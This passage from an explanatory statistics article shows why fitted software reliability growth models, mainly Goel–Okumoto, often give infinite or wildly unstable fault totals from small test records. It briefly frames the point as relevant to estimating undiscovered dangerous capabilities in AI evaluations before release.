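# Why early discovery data cannot fix the total number of faults, and what that means for AI evaluations before release

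## What does an estimate of the total number of faults claim, and how is it made?

Software reliability growth models are statistical methods for estimating how many faults a program still contains from the record of its testing. Testers log each new fault together with the amount of testing that came before it, fit a curve to the running count of faults, and extend the curve to the level where it flattens out, which is the estimated total. Engineers have used such models since the early 1970s, and the best known is the Goel–Okumoto model, which A. L. Goel and K. Okumoto published in 1979. Developers of AI systems face a similar question before a release, when their testers have found some dangerous capabilities or ways around the safeguards and they want to know how many they have missed.

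### Faults, failures and testing effort

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) defines a fault as a defect in the code and a failure as the misbehaviour that follows when some input triggers the fault. For example, a payroll program that divides by hours worked has a fault if it doesn't check for zero hours. The fault may cause no trouble for years, until an employee takes a month's leave and the program crashes, which is a failure. If the program crashes again the next month from the same fault, there have been two failures but only one fault.

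The models here use a count of distinct faults, each entered once, when testing first reveals it. Problem reports have to be screened to get that count. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, estimated that 30 to 40% of the problem reports filed during testing at the computer maker Tandem were duplicates or not defects, and analysts needed about two weeks to sort through 90% of the reports.

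The discovery curve plots the number of faults found so far against testing effort. Effort can be measured in calendar time, number of tests run, or execution time, which is the hours a processor spends running the software. The choice matters because the models treat every unit of effort as equally likely to find a fault. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while other tests took 24 hours and put the software under much more stress, so a plain count of tests would have treated very different amounts of work as equal. Below, T is the total effort so far (the test window) and n is the number of faults found in it.

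Managers want to know the total because subtracting the faults already found gives the number that remain. If a program has 100 faults and testers have found 90, shipping it may be reasonable; if it has 300, it probably isn't. Wood says the estimate helps managers decide whether to ship, how much more testing to pay for, and how many support staff to hire. He preferred estimating the number of remaining faults to forecasting the failure rate, because an hour of testing is hard to convert into an hour of customer use, whereas the number of remaining faults at least sets an upper limit on how many different failures customers can encounter. Other analysts also use the fitted curve in cost calculations. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses it to choose a release date that balances the cost of more testing against the cost of repairs under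 warranty.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

The idea behind the model is that new faults turn up more slowly as fewer remain. Let a be the total, b the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault, and m(t) the expected number found by effort t. Then a − m(t) faults remain on average, and the curve climbs at the rate

dm/dt = b(a − m(t)).

With no faults found at the start, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

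and the discovery rate at effort t is ab·e^(−bt). The rate starts at ab and loses the same proportion with every hour. If b is 0.05 per hour, the loss is about 5% an hour, and after 14 hours testers should have found half of the faults.

That curve is an average, and actual counts scatter around it. Goel and Okumoto modeled the finds as a Poisson process with a changing rate, so the counts in separate stretches of testing are independent, and the count by effort t follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(t). The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so where the curve is at 9, the actual count will typically be off by about 3.

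The estimate assumes that developers repair each fault as soon as testers find it, that repairs introduce no new faults, that all faults are equally easy to find, and that every hour of testing is equally productive. Wood compared a similar list of assumptions with Tandem's practice and found that few fully held. Repairs were late and sometimes introduced defects, developers kept adding features during the test, and tests of unusual "corner" cases were sometimes more productive per hour than other tests.

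*Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) defines the total number of faults, *a*, as the number of unique faults one would expect to discover with indefinite testing. Wood calls it the expected number of defects in the code, which is a larger claim, because the code may contain defects that no test of this kind could trigger, and these add nothing to the discovery curve. Tandem also counted only the two most severe of its four classes of defect, so its totals exclude less severe defects. An estimate of *a* is therefore a forecast of about how many faults of the counted kind would be found if the same kind of testing went on forever and the discovery rate kept falling in the same way.

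Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, had earlier proposed a model in which the total number of faults is a fixed but unknown whole number N. After i − 1 finds, N − i + 1 faults remain, and the discovery rate is b(N − i + 1) until the next find. With N = 20 and b = 0.05 per hour, the rate starts at one fault an hour, drops to 0.95 after the first find, and is 0.05 when one fault remains. That last fault takes 20 hours to find on average, after which the rate is zero. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the rate falls smoothly regardless of what the testers find, and it never reaches zero.

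The expected curve has the same form in both models. Jean (1998), in *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability*, explains that if N is itself a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean a, the Jelinski–Moranda model becomes the Goel–Okumoto model. Testers cannot tell from a single test record which model is right, because they see only one draw of N. The choice still affects how precisely they can estimate the total. Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen (1988), in *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, showed that the estimate has a larger variance under Goel–Okumoto. This makes sense because even someone who knew that a was exactly 20 would expect the number of faults in a particular program to differ from 20 by four or five. They thought the Jelinski–Moranda model was much more realistic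 and the Goel–Okumoto model was perhaps best regarded as a convenient approximation to it.

### Fitting the curve

The usual way to get a and b from a test record is maximum likelihood, which means picking the values under which the observed record is most probable. Suppose testers found n faults at efforts t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, all within the window T. Jean derives the likelihood by cutting the window into very thin slices. Each slice without a find contributes the probability of finding nothing there, and each slice with a find contributes the discovery rate at that moment. Multiplied together, they give

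L(a, b) = (ab)ⁿ · e^(−b(t₁ + … + tₙ)) · e^(−a(1 − e^(−bT))).

At the peak, the logarithm of L has zero slope in both a and b. Those two requirements are the estimating equations:

a = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

n/b − aT·e^(−bT) = t₁ + … + tₙ

Putting the expression for a into the equation for b, and dividing by nT, leaves an equation with b as its only unknown:

1/(bT) − 1/(e^(bT) − 1) = t̄/T,

where t̄ is the average of the discovery times. No formula solves it for b, but a computer finds the answer by trial in an instant, and a follows.

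The fitted curve always passes through n, the number of faults found, at the end of the window. The fitted total is therefore n divided by 1 − e^(−bT), the estimated fraction found. For a given n and T, the total depends only on b, and the record affects b only through t̄/T, the average discovery time as a fraction of the window. Two test records with the same n, T and average discovery time give the same total, even if their individual discovery times differ.

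In an invented example, a 10-hour test finds eight faults, at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.5, 7 and 9 hours, so the average discovery time is 4 hours. The equation gives b = 0.123 per hour, an estimated 71% of faults found, and a total of 11.3. If each fault had turned up half an hour later, the average would be 4.5 hours, b would be 0.060, the fraction found 45%, and the total 17.7. The estimated number of faults still to find would roughly triple, from 3 to 10. If the average reaches the midpoint of the test, the equations have no finite solution.

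Some analysts instead use least squares, choosing the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the observed cumulative counts. Wood did this with a spreadsheet optimiser, and the same procedure works for any other growth curve.

### Why early discoveries carry little information about the total

When bt is small, e^(−bt) is close to 1 − bt + b²t²/2, and the expected curve becomes

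m(t) ≈ abt − ab²t²/2.

The term abt is a straight line with slope ab. A total a of 20 faults and a rate per fault b of 0.05 per hour give a slope of one fault per hour, but so do 200 and 0.005, or 2,000 and 0.0005, so the slope alone cannot distinguish these pairs. Only the bend in the curve, the term ab²t²/2, separates a from b, and it is tiny early in a test. As a share of the straight line, the bend is bt/2, or about half the fraction of faults found. When testers have found a tenth of the faults, the curve is about 5% below the line. A Poisson count of n varies by about 1/√n of its size, so chance alone can easily produce a 5% shortfall until the count reaches several hundred.

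The expected counts for the first two of these systems, worked out from the full formula, show how long the likeness lasts.

| Testing effort (hours) | a = 20, b = 0.05 | a = 200, b = 0.005 | Straight line, one fault per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.87 | 9.75 | 10 |
| 40 | 17.3 | 36.3 | 40 |

After two hours, the expected numbers of faults found in the two systems differ by less than a tenth of a fault. After ten hours, they differ by just under two, but either count would typically vary by about three through chance. By then, about 12 faults remain in the small system and about 190 in the large one.

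The tester also doesn't know that the starting rate was one fault per hour and has to estimate it from the same few finds. Eight faults in ten hours is what one would expect from a total of 20 with b near 0.05, and equally from a total of 200 with b near 0.004. The tester can only distinguish them by timing, by checking whether finds were scarcer in the second half of the test than in the first. At ten hours, the small system should have produced 4.4 faults in the first half and 3.4 in the second, against 4.9 and 4.8 for the large one, a difference too small to detect in a single run. At 40 hours, the halves are 12.6 and 4.7 against 19.0 and 17.2, and the small system's slowdown is clear. By then testers have found 86% of the faults in the small system but only 18% of those in the large one, whose curve is still within 10% of a straight line.

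A visible bend in the data doesn't establish that the total is finite. Musa and Okumoto proposed a growth curve of the form α·ln(1 + βt), which rises without limit. Its early expansion is αβt − αβ²t²/2, the same two terms as before with α in place of a and β in place of b. With α = a = 20 and β = b = 0.05, it gives 8.1 expected faults at ten hours, where the Goel–Okumoto curve gives 7.9. At 40 hours the two curves give 22.0 and 17.3. Wood thought the unlimited curve was untrue in theory but perhaps good enough in practice, since developers usually rewrite a program before anyone has found all its faults. When an analyst estimates a finite total from early data, the total is finite because the analyst chose a curve with a limit.

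The bend can also have causes other than faults running out. Wood points out that features added during a test may flatten it, while rerunning old tests, which are less likely to find new faults, may sharpen it. The discovery rate can even rise at first if testing starts badly, for example because early tests repeat what developers have already tried. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that these models might not give reasonable results when a record shows no slowdown.

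Jean describes a word-processing system in regular use that had produced 278 recorded failures. The Goel–Okumoto model, fitted to all of them, gave an estimated total of 402 faults, with a 95% confidence interval from 326 to 494. Jean then fitted the model again to only the first 22 failures, which covered about 1.5% of the running time, without requiring the estimates to be positive. The fitted curve bent upwards, which gave a meaningless total of −6. Jean explained that testing had not gone on long enough to provide much information about the total.

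## When does the fitted total become infinite?

Jean's total of −6 came from the estimating equations, not from a computing error. The equations have a finite, positive solution for some test records but not for others, depending on the average discovery time t̄. The fitted total is finite if t̄ falls before the midpoint of the test window. If t̄ falls at the midpoint or later, the likelihood keeps rising as the total grows, so no finite total fits best.

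### Why the midpoint is the border

Eliminating a from the two estimating equations left a single equation for b. With x written for bT, it is

1/x − 1/(e^x − 1) = t̄/T.

By the end of the test, the discovery rate has dropped to e^(−x) times its starting value, and the fitted fraction of faults found is 1 − e^(−x). The left side is the expected average position of discoveries in the test window, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a given x. It is 0.418 for x = 1 (63% of faults found), 0.343 for x = 2 (86%), and 0.193 for x = 5 (99%). Fitting the model means finding the x that matches the observed average.

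The proof follows Jean, who eliminated a first and then looked at how the left side behaves as x varies.

1. When x is close to 0, 1/(e^x − 1) is close to 1/x − 1/2 + x/12, so the left side is close to 1/2 − x/12. It tends to 1/2 as x shrinks.
2. When x is very large, both terms vanish and the left side tends to 0.
3. In between, the left side always falls. Its slope is −1/x² + 1/(e^(x/2) − e^(−x/2))², and because e^(x/2) − e^(−x/2) is larger than x for every positive x, the negative term is always the bigger one.

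The left side therefore takes each value strictly between 0 and 1/2 exactly once, so the equation has a positive solution for b if and only if t̄/T is below 1/2, and that solution is unique. With a eliminated, the slope of the log-likelihood in b is nT times the difference between the left side and t̄/T. If t̄/T is below 1/2, the slope is positive for b below the solution and negative above it, so the solution is the likelihood's single peak. If t̄/T is 1/2 or more, the slope is negative for every positive b, and the likelihood keeps rising as b shrinks towards 0.

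As b approaches 0, a grows without limit, but the starting rate ab approaches n/T. The curve becomes a straight line from zero to the final count, which corresponds to a constant rate of n/T discoveries per unit of effort. An infinite fitted total therefore means that no curve in the Goel–Okumoto family fits the record better than a straight line.

If t̄ lies beyond the midpoint, the equation has a solution again if the analyst allows b to be negative. Then e^(−bT) is greater than 1, so a is negative too. Their product ab is still positive, so the curve still rises, but the discovery rate now grows exponentially. Jean points out that a is then no longer the expected total, because the curve has no upper limit. A program that allows only positive values will increase a until it reaches some built-in limit, and the total it reports will depend on that limit.

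### A 30-day test

Suppose a team tests a system for 30 days and finds faults after 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18 days. The average discovery time is 7.8 days, or 0.26 of the window, and the equation gives x = 3.39. By this estimate, the team has found 96.6% of the faults, and the total is 5/0.966, or about 5.2.

Now suppose that the team also found one, two or three faults in the last few days.

| Discoveries (days) | n | Average day | b per day | Fitted total |
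|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6, 11, 18 | 5 | 7.8 | 0.113 | 5.2 |
| the same, and 29 | 6 | 11.3 | 0.051 | 7.7 |
| the same, and 27, 29 | 7 | 13.6 | 0.019 | 16.0 |
| the same, and 25, 27, 29 | 8 | 15.0 | 0 | infinite |

Two late discoveries raise the estimated number of faults still to find from 0.2 to 9, and a third makes it infinite. These are only point estimates, and even for the first record, a likelihood-based 95% interval for the total has no upper limit.

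Near the border, a simple approximation shows why the total moves so fast. If the average discovery time beats the midpoint by d days, the expansion in step 1 gives

a ≈ n(1/2 + T/(12d)).

In a 30-day test, the fitted total is about three times n if the average discovery time is one day before the midpoint, and 5.5 times n if it is half a day before. In the eight-discovery record, moving the find on day 25 to day 24 puts the average an eighth of a day before the midpoint and gives a fitted total of 164. Moving it to day 26 instead gives −156. The two records differ only by two days in the timing of one fault, and a manager would not want to treat them differently.

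Time without discoveries at the end of testing lowers the fitted total, because it lengthens the window without changing the average discovery time. If the team with eight discoveries tests for one more day and finds nothing, the total drops from infinity to 45. After ten such days it is 10.1. Jean advises testers who get no finite estimate to keep observing before drawing any conclusion. Any record will eventually give a finite total if discoveries stop for long enough.

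Whether the fitted total is infinite depends little on the amount of data. A single fault gives a total of 1.1 if it is found on day 10 of 30, and an infinite total if it is found on day 16. Because only the average discovery day matters, the result can conflict with what a person would infer from the dates. Finds on days 1, 2, 3, 28 and 29 average 12.6 and give a total of 8, although two of the five came in the last three days. Finds on days 16 to 20, followed by ten days without any, average 18 and give no finite total.

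### The Laplace trend statistic

Testers already had a standard way to ask whether discoveries are slowing down. If faults arrive at a constant rate, then, given that there are n of them, their times are scattered evenly over the window. Each has mean T/2 and variance T²/12, so their average has a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The Laplace trend statistic is the distance of the observed average from the midpoint in those units:

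U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

In a test of fixed length, the fitted Goel–Okumoto total is finite exactly when the mean discovery time t̄ is before the midpoint of the test, which is also exactly when the Laplace statistic U is negative.

For the four records in the table, U is −1.86, −1.04, −0.44 and 0. Evidence of a slowdown at the usual one-sided 5% level requires U below about −1.64, which only the first record meets. The model can fit a finite total on much weaker evidence. It gives 16 for the record with U = −0.44, even though a constant-rate process would produce discoveries at least that early about a third of the time. The slowdown behind that estimate may therefore be noise, but an analyst who sees only the total can't tell.

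Gaudoin (1992), in *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, proved that the test is optimal for detecting reliability growth under several of the best-known models, including Goel–Okumoto. In the Goel–Okumoto case, this is because, once n is known, the likelihood ratio between a falling rate and a constant one depends on the record only through the sum of the discovery times, which is what U measures. If the model is right, no other test on the same record has a better chance of detecting the slowdown.

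The sign of U reliably shows whether the fitted total is finite only when the team fixes the length of the test in advance. Some teams instead stop at a set number of faults, as happened with two of the four records that Jean analysed. The last discovery then falls at the end of the window and raises the average discovery time. If a test stops at its eighth fault, the discovery times of the first seven must average less than 43% of the window for the fitted total to be finite. The Laplace statistic for such a test leaves out the final fault and compares the average of the other seven with 50%, so U can be negative when the fitted total is infinite.

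### The word-processing record

Jean cut the record at an arbitrary point, for illustration, after 0.84 million of its 54.9 million seconds of running time. The 22 failures up to that point were well past the border where the fitted total becomes infinite. The estimate of b was −1.84 per million seconds, with a 95% interval from −3.67 to −0.01. The fitted total was −6.0, with an interval from −17.0 to −2.1, which is impossible because a count of faults cannot be negative.

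The fitted b implies that the 22 failures came, on average, about 62% of the way through the shortened window, which makes U about 2.0. The fitted discovery rate rises from 11 per million seconds at the start to about 52 at the end. Jean attributed the negative total to too short a period of testing. That is surely part of the explanation, but a constant-rate process would produce a U that high only about 2% of the time, and a falling rate would do so even less often. The failure rate may really have been rising early in the system's use.

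The fit to all 278 failures, with a total of 402 and b near 0.021, predicts about 7 failures in the first 0.84 million seconds, but 22 occurred. So the Goel–Okumoto curve describes the start of this record poorly even when it is fitted to all the data. The confidence interval around the 402 is calculated as if the model were correct, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

### Weekly counts

Many teams log only how many faults they found each week. Jean derived the condition for that case as well, and in 1998 knew of no earlier published version for the Goel–Okumoto model. If nₖ is the number found between times tₖ₋₁ and tₖ, a finite total exists if and only if

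Σ nₖ(tₖ₋₁ + tₖ)/2 < nT/2.

The analyst places every fault at the middle of the week it was found and checks whether the average discovery time falls in the first half of the test. If the test has K weeks of equal length, the fitted total is finite only when the average week number is below (K + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for a ten-week test.

Grouping discoveries into blocks of time can change whether the fitted total is infinite. Suppose the team with eight discoveries had logged them in five blocks of six days. The counts would be 3, 1, 1, 0 and 3, and the average block number would be 2.875, just under the limit of 3. The fitted total would then be about 30, whereas it is infinite when calculated from the exact days.

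### Earlier proofs and other models

Littlewood and Verrall studied the same question for the Jelinski–Moranda model in 1981. Jean credits the Goel–Okumoto condition to Geert Moek, who published it in 1984, as do Geurts and colleagues, though analysts may know it from a 1993 paper by Hossain and Dahiya. Moek solved for the total first, which makes the algebra harder.

Moek also gave a slightly looser criterion for Jelinski–Moranda, which can be rearranged to require an average discovery time below T/2 + T/(2n). With eight discoveries in 30 days, the limit is 16.9 days, so the record that averages 15 has a finite fitted total, and the best-fitting whole number is 14. But that record is only about 1.2 times as probable with 14 faults as with an infinite number, so the evidence for a finite total is weak. The extra term T/(2n) shrinks as discoveries accumulate, so the two models have nearly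 the same limit when many faults have been found.

Jean worked out conditions for two other curves. The logarithmic curve of Musa and Okumoto, which rises without limit, has the same condition as Goel–Okumoto and also becomes a straight line at the border. The delayed S-shaped model of Yamada and colleagues, in which the discovery rate rises before it falls, only needs the average discovery time to come before two-thirds of the window for a finite total. Fitted to the same eight discoveries, it gives a total of 10.7. An analyst with this record could therefore report 10.7, 14 or infinity, depending on the model, and eight data points provide almost no basis for choosing one.

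An infinite total is unlikely when a program has many faults. Geurts and colleagues proved for the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models that, if the number of faults grows while the length of the test stays fixed, the probability that the estimates exist approaches 1. van Pul (1992), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability*, extended the large-sample theory to a wider class of models, but assumed that the estimates exist. Both let the number of faults grow rather than the length of the test, because testers would find every fault in a long enough test and the estimate would trivially be right. These results are reassuring for a program with hundreds of faults, but when Jean simulated programs with about 15 faults, half of them found, more than a quarter of the records had no finite total.

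## How often does chance decide the answer?

The fitted total is finite only if the average discovery time falls before the midpoint of the record. In a short record, chance can put the average on either side, so the fit may give no finite total even though the faults are running out, or a small, reassuring total even though the discovery rate has not dropped.

### A real slowdown with no finite total

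Littlewood and Sofer pointed out in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that even data simulated from the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which faults always run out, sometimes show no decline. Jean measured how often this happens under Goel–Okumoto. For each simulated program, Jean drew the number of faults from a Poisson distribution with mean a, gave every fault a random discovery time, and dropped the faults whose time fell after the test ended. The test was long enough to find either 50% or 90% of the faults on average. Jean drew 2,000 samples for each of five totals at both lengths and counted those with no finite estimate.

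A short calculation predicts the results when the test finds half the faults. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, give the distribution of discovery times in a test of fixed length. Once the number found is known, the times behave like independent draws from the density

b·e^(−bt) / (1 − e^(−bT)), for t between 0 and T.

They work with the Jelinski–Moranda model, but the density is the same under Goel–Okumoto.

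1. If the test finds half the faults on average, e^(−bT) is 1/2 and bT is 0.693. The average position of a discovery in the window is then 1/0.693 − 1, or 0.4427.
2. The Laplace statistic U multiplies the distance from the midpoint by √(12n). Its average is therefore (0.4427 − 0.5)·√(12n), which is −0.1985√n. Its standard deviation is 0.99, close enough to 1.
3. The fit has no finite total when U is zero or more. If U is roughly normal, the chance of that is Φ(−0.1985√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

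Using the expected number found, a/2, for n gives the last column below.

| Total (a) | Expected number found | No finite total, Jean's simulation | No finite total, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The agreement is good. The largest gap, at a = 25, is about two standard errors of a simulation with 2,000 samples, so it may well be noise. When Jean counted faults in 5, 10 or 15 blocks of time instead of using exact times, slightly more samples had no finite total.

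By the approximation, a team that has found half the faults needs about 70 discoveries, out of about 140 faults, to reduce the chance of getting no finite estimate of the total to 5%. With 35 discoveries out of 70 faults, the chance is about one in eight, though few teams would think that was too little data.

The problem nearly disappears late in testing. With 90% of faults found, Jean got no finite estimate in 24 of 2,000 samples (1.2%) for a = 15, in four (0.2%) for a = 25, and in none for the larger totals. The same approximation, with 0.61 in place of 0.1985, gives 1.2% and 0.2% for the two smallest programs.

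For the same number of discoveries, the chance of getting no finite estimate of the total is higher earlier in testing. When ten of 20 faults have been found, the chance is about 27%. When ten of 100 have been found, it is 46%, and it approaches 50% as the fraction found shrinks. Spreij (1985) reached the same limit in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* for the early testing of large systems under the Jelinski–Moranda model.

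*Confidence Intervals for Reliability Growth Models with Small Sample Sizes*, by Quigley and Walls, includes an example where a Goel–Okumoto fit would have given no finite total. The data are a synthetic version of the real test record for a complex electronic system. Testers found no faults in the first 500 hours, three in the next 500, and one in the 500 after that. After 1,000 hours, all three discoveries lay in the second half of the window, so the fit would have given no finite total. After 1,500 hours, placing each fault at the middle of its block gives an average discovery time of 875 hours, still past the midpoint of 750. This needn't mean that the system was full of faults, because with four expected discoveries and half the faults found, the approximation gives a 35% chance of no finite total.

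### A finite total with no slowdown

Now suppose that discoveries arrive at a constant rate, so that nothing in the record points to a limit. Replacing each time t in a record with T − t gives a mirror-image record that is just as probable. If the average discovery time is before the midpoint in one, it is after the midpoint in the other. The fitted total is therefore finite in exactly half of such tests, whether they produce five discoveries or 500.

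False totals become less reassuring as the number of discoveries grows. The fitted fraction of faults found is at least 80% when the average discovery time falls in the first 37.1% of the window, and at least 50% when it falls in the first 44.3%. The percentages below are original calculations based on the exact distribution of a sum of n uniform random numbers, which Spreij also used for tests that stop at a set number of faults.

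| Discoveries (n) | Any finite total | Fitted fraction found at least 50% | Fitted fraction found at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 20 | 50% | 19% | 2% |

With five discoveries at a constant rate, about one team in six would conclude that it had found at least four-fifths of the faults. Among teams that got a finite total, the share would be one in three. Half of those finite totals would be below about 7.5, so the typical team with a finite total would believe it had two or three faults left to find. With 20 discoveries, the typical finite total is about 49, and with 100 it is about 480. These totals are still wrong, but a manager is unlikely to relax on seeing an estimate that, as in the last case, leaves about four-fifths of the faults to be found.

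The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a high fitted fraction appears when the search is nearly finished than when the discovery rate is constant. If a test really has found 80% of the faults, the fitted fraction comes out at 80% or more slightly over half the time. With five discoveries, that is only about three times as often as when the rate is constant. The ratio is about six with ten discoveries and more than 20 with twenty. Someone who first thought a constant rate and an 80% finished search equally likely should still give the constant rate about one chance in four after seeing five discoveries and a fitted fraction of at least 80%.

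On its own, a finite estimate is weak evidence that the number of faults is limited. If 15 faults exist and the test has found half of them, the fit gives a finite total in about 71% of tests, compared with 50% under a constant discovery rate. A ratio of 1.4 barely changes anyone's opinion. An infinite estimate is only slightly stronger evidence for a constant rate, since it occurs in 50% of tests under that rate and 29% when 15 faults exist.

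### A single discovery

With one discovery, the average discovery time is the time of that discovery, so the fitted total is finite exactly when the fault is found in the first half of the test. In a 30-day test, the fitted total is 1.03 if the fault is found on day 7.5, 1.4 if on day 12, 3.0 if on day 14 and 8.8 if on day 14.7. If the fault is found on day 15 or later, the total is infinite.

The chance that the single discovery falls in the first half follows from the density above. It is

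(1 − e^(−bT/2)) / (1 − e^(−bT)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bT/2)).

With one discovery, the chance that the fit gives a finite total is 1/(1 + √(1 − f)), where f is the true fraction of faults the test finds on average. That chance is 50% if the discovery rate is constant, 51% if the test finds a tenth of the faults, 59% if it finds half, and 76% if it finds 90%. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, a finite total from one discovery is at most twice as likely in a nearly finished search as at a constant rate.

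The estimate can still look precise. At a constant rate, the fitted fraction is at least 80% in 37% of tests with one discovery and in 16% of tests with five. So when the rate is constant, a team that has found fewer faults will more often think it has nearly finished.

The Jelinski–Moranda model gives different estimates, but they are no better. By the criteria of Finkelstein and colleagues, if testers find only one fault, the estimated total is always one, even if they found it in the last minute of the test. This implies that the program has no faults left. If testers find nothing, the estimate is zero.

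### Stricter tests and longer tests

A team could report a finite total only if the Laplace statistic shows a slowdown at the one-sided 5% level. Under this rule, a constant rate would produce a false finite total 5% of the time instead of 50%, but the rule would reject most correct totals when discoveries are few. If the test has found half the faults, a rough calculation with the same normal approximation gives a 14% chance of meeting the rule with 7.5 expected discoveries, 40% with 50, and 63% with 100.

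Longer testing helps, because a constant rate and a falling one eventually produce very different records. But the team has to decide in advance how much longer to test. If it keeps checking the fit and stops as soon as the total is finite, it will more often mistake a constant rate for a falling one. Suppose the first fault turns up after four days. Once day 8 passes without a second fault, the first lies before the midpoint of testing and the estimated total becomes finite. At a constant rate, the second fault has an even chance of taking longer to find than the first, so half of such teams would stop before finding it. The others would get further chances to stop after each later discovery.

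Some of the chance remains however long the test runs. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) shows that the estimates do not converge to the true parameter values even as the test length goes to infinity. An endless test would reveal how many faults one program had, but not *a*, the average for programs of its kind. This is a problem for someone trying to learn that average, but not for a manager who only wants to know about the program at hand. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of the number of faults does converge to the true number.

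Chance is a less likely explanation for an infinite estimate when the failure record is long. Littlewood and Sofer found that in real data, infinite estimates mostly occur early in debugging, when the sample is small. But for one system in John Musa's collection of failure records, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. If those failures had been half of the total, the chance of having no finite estimate at that point would be under 1%. Either the testers had found only a small part of the faults, or the failure rate was not falling in the way the model assumes.

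Another of Musa's systems had the opposite problem. From the 25th failure onwards, the fitted total kept equalling the number of faults already found, which implied that none remained, but each time the program failed again. A constant failure rate would almost never produce such an estimate from 25 failures, so the rate had probably dropped. Plausibly, the easily found faults were gone and the harder ones remained. Littlewood and Sofer doubted the assumption that every repair improves a program by the same amount, since a repair may remove a fault that causes many failures or one that causes few.

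## How wide is the range of totals that the data allow?

The fitted total is the value of a that makes the test record most probable, but many other values may make it nearly as probable. A likelihood-ratio interval collects them. For each candidate total, the analyst holds a at that value, chooses the best b to go with it, and measures how much worse the fit has become:

D(a) = 2·[log L at the best fit − log L at the best fit with the total held at a].

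D is zero at the fitted total and grows as the fit gets worse. The 95% interval contains every total a for which D is at most 3.84. Under large-sample theory, D at the true total follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

### Why there is often no upper limit

When the analyst holds a at larger and larger values, the best fit approaches a constant-rate process, a limit that Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, also describe. D therefore doesn't rise forever. It levels off at the value for a constant rate, which is

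D(∞) = 2n·[log(x / (1 − e^(−x))) − x·t̄/T],

where x is the fitted bT. On the way there D never turns back, because the estimating equations have only one solution and so the likelihood has only one peak. If D(∞) is below 3.84, no total is large enough to fall outside the interval. D(∞) is also the statistic of the likelihood-ratio test for a constant rate, so the 95% interval has no upper limit exactly when that test can't reject a constant rate at the 5% level.

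In the 30-day test with faults found on days 1, 3, 6, 11 and 18, the fitted total was 5.2, so the search looked nearly finished. The other totals fit as follows.

| Total held at (a) | D(a) |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 3.05 |
| 50 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 3.61 |
| infinite | 3.74 |

D(∞) is 3.74, just under the threshold, so the interval has no upper limit. Nearly all of the loss of fit occurs between totals of 5 and 20 faults. Totals above 20 fit the record almost equally well, and D rises by only 0.13 from 100 faults to infinitely many.

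The range depends a lot on the confidence level. At 90%, the threshold is 2.71 and the upper limit is about 14. The same record could pass the Laplace test for a slowdown at the one-sided 5% level because that test requires weaker evidence than a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail.

If the team tests for one more day and finds no new faults, D(∞) rises to 4.03 and the upper limit becomes about 69. The limit falls to 14 after five such days and to 11 after ten.

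These finite limits depend on the Goel–Okumoto curve, in which the total can be infinite only if the discovery rate is constant. Barendregt and van Pul studied Littlewood's model, in which some faults are easier to find than others and the total can be infinite even if the discovery rate falls. The limiting curve is Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve. When both curves are fitted to the 40-day record, the five discoveries are about half as probable under the best logarithmic curve as under the best Goel–Okumoto curve, which is a small difference. So the upper limit of 11 rules out a constant rate, but not an unlimited supply of faults that are harder and harder to find.

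Other counting problems with an uncertain detection rate behave the same way. *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* includes an example with five observed events, an expected background of 2.5 and a detection efficiency of about 0.2. The upper limit on the signal at 90% confidence is 85.9 when the standard error of the efficiency is 0.1, but there is no upper limit when the standard error is 0.15. If the efficiency could plausibly be close to zero, five events are compatible with a signal of any size, just as five faults are compatible with any total if b may be close to zero.

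### How many discoveries a finite upper limit takes

The formula for D(∞) also gives the number of discoveries at which a finite upper limit becomes as likely as not. Suppose the test has found a fraction f of the faults on average, so that x = −log(1 − f). The average discovery time then has its expected position in the window, 1/x − 1/(e^x − 1). Putting this into the formula and setting D(∞) to 3.84 gives

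n = 1.92 / [log(x/f) + x(1 − f)/f − 1].

| Fraction found | Discoveries needed for even odds | Total faults this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 4,150 | about 41,500 |
| 25% | 559 | about 2,200 |
| 50% | 98 | about 196 |
| 60% | 57 | 95 |
| 75% | 26 | about 35 |
| 90% | 10 | about 11 |

These are original calculations. They assume that the average discovery time is equally likely to fall above or below its expected value, which is slightly inaccurate for the smallest counts. An even chance of a finite upper limit is also a low standard. For an 80% chance with half the faults found, a team needs about 200 discoveries.

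A finite upper limit on the total requires more data than a finite estimate. When half the faults have been found, 70 discoveries nearly always give a finite estimate but give a finite upper limit only about 38% of the time.

### Why symmetric intervals mislead

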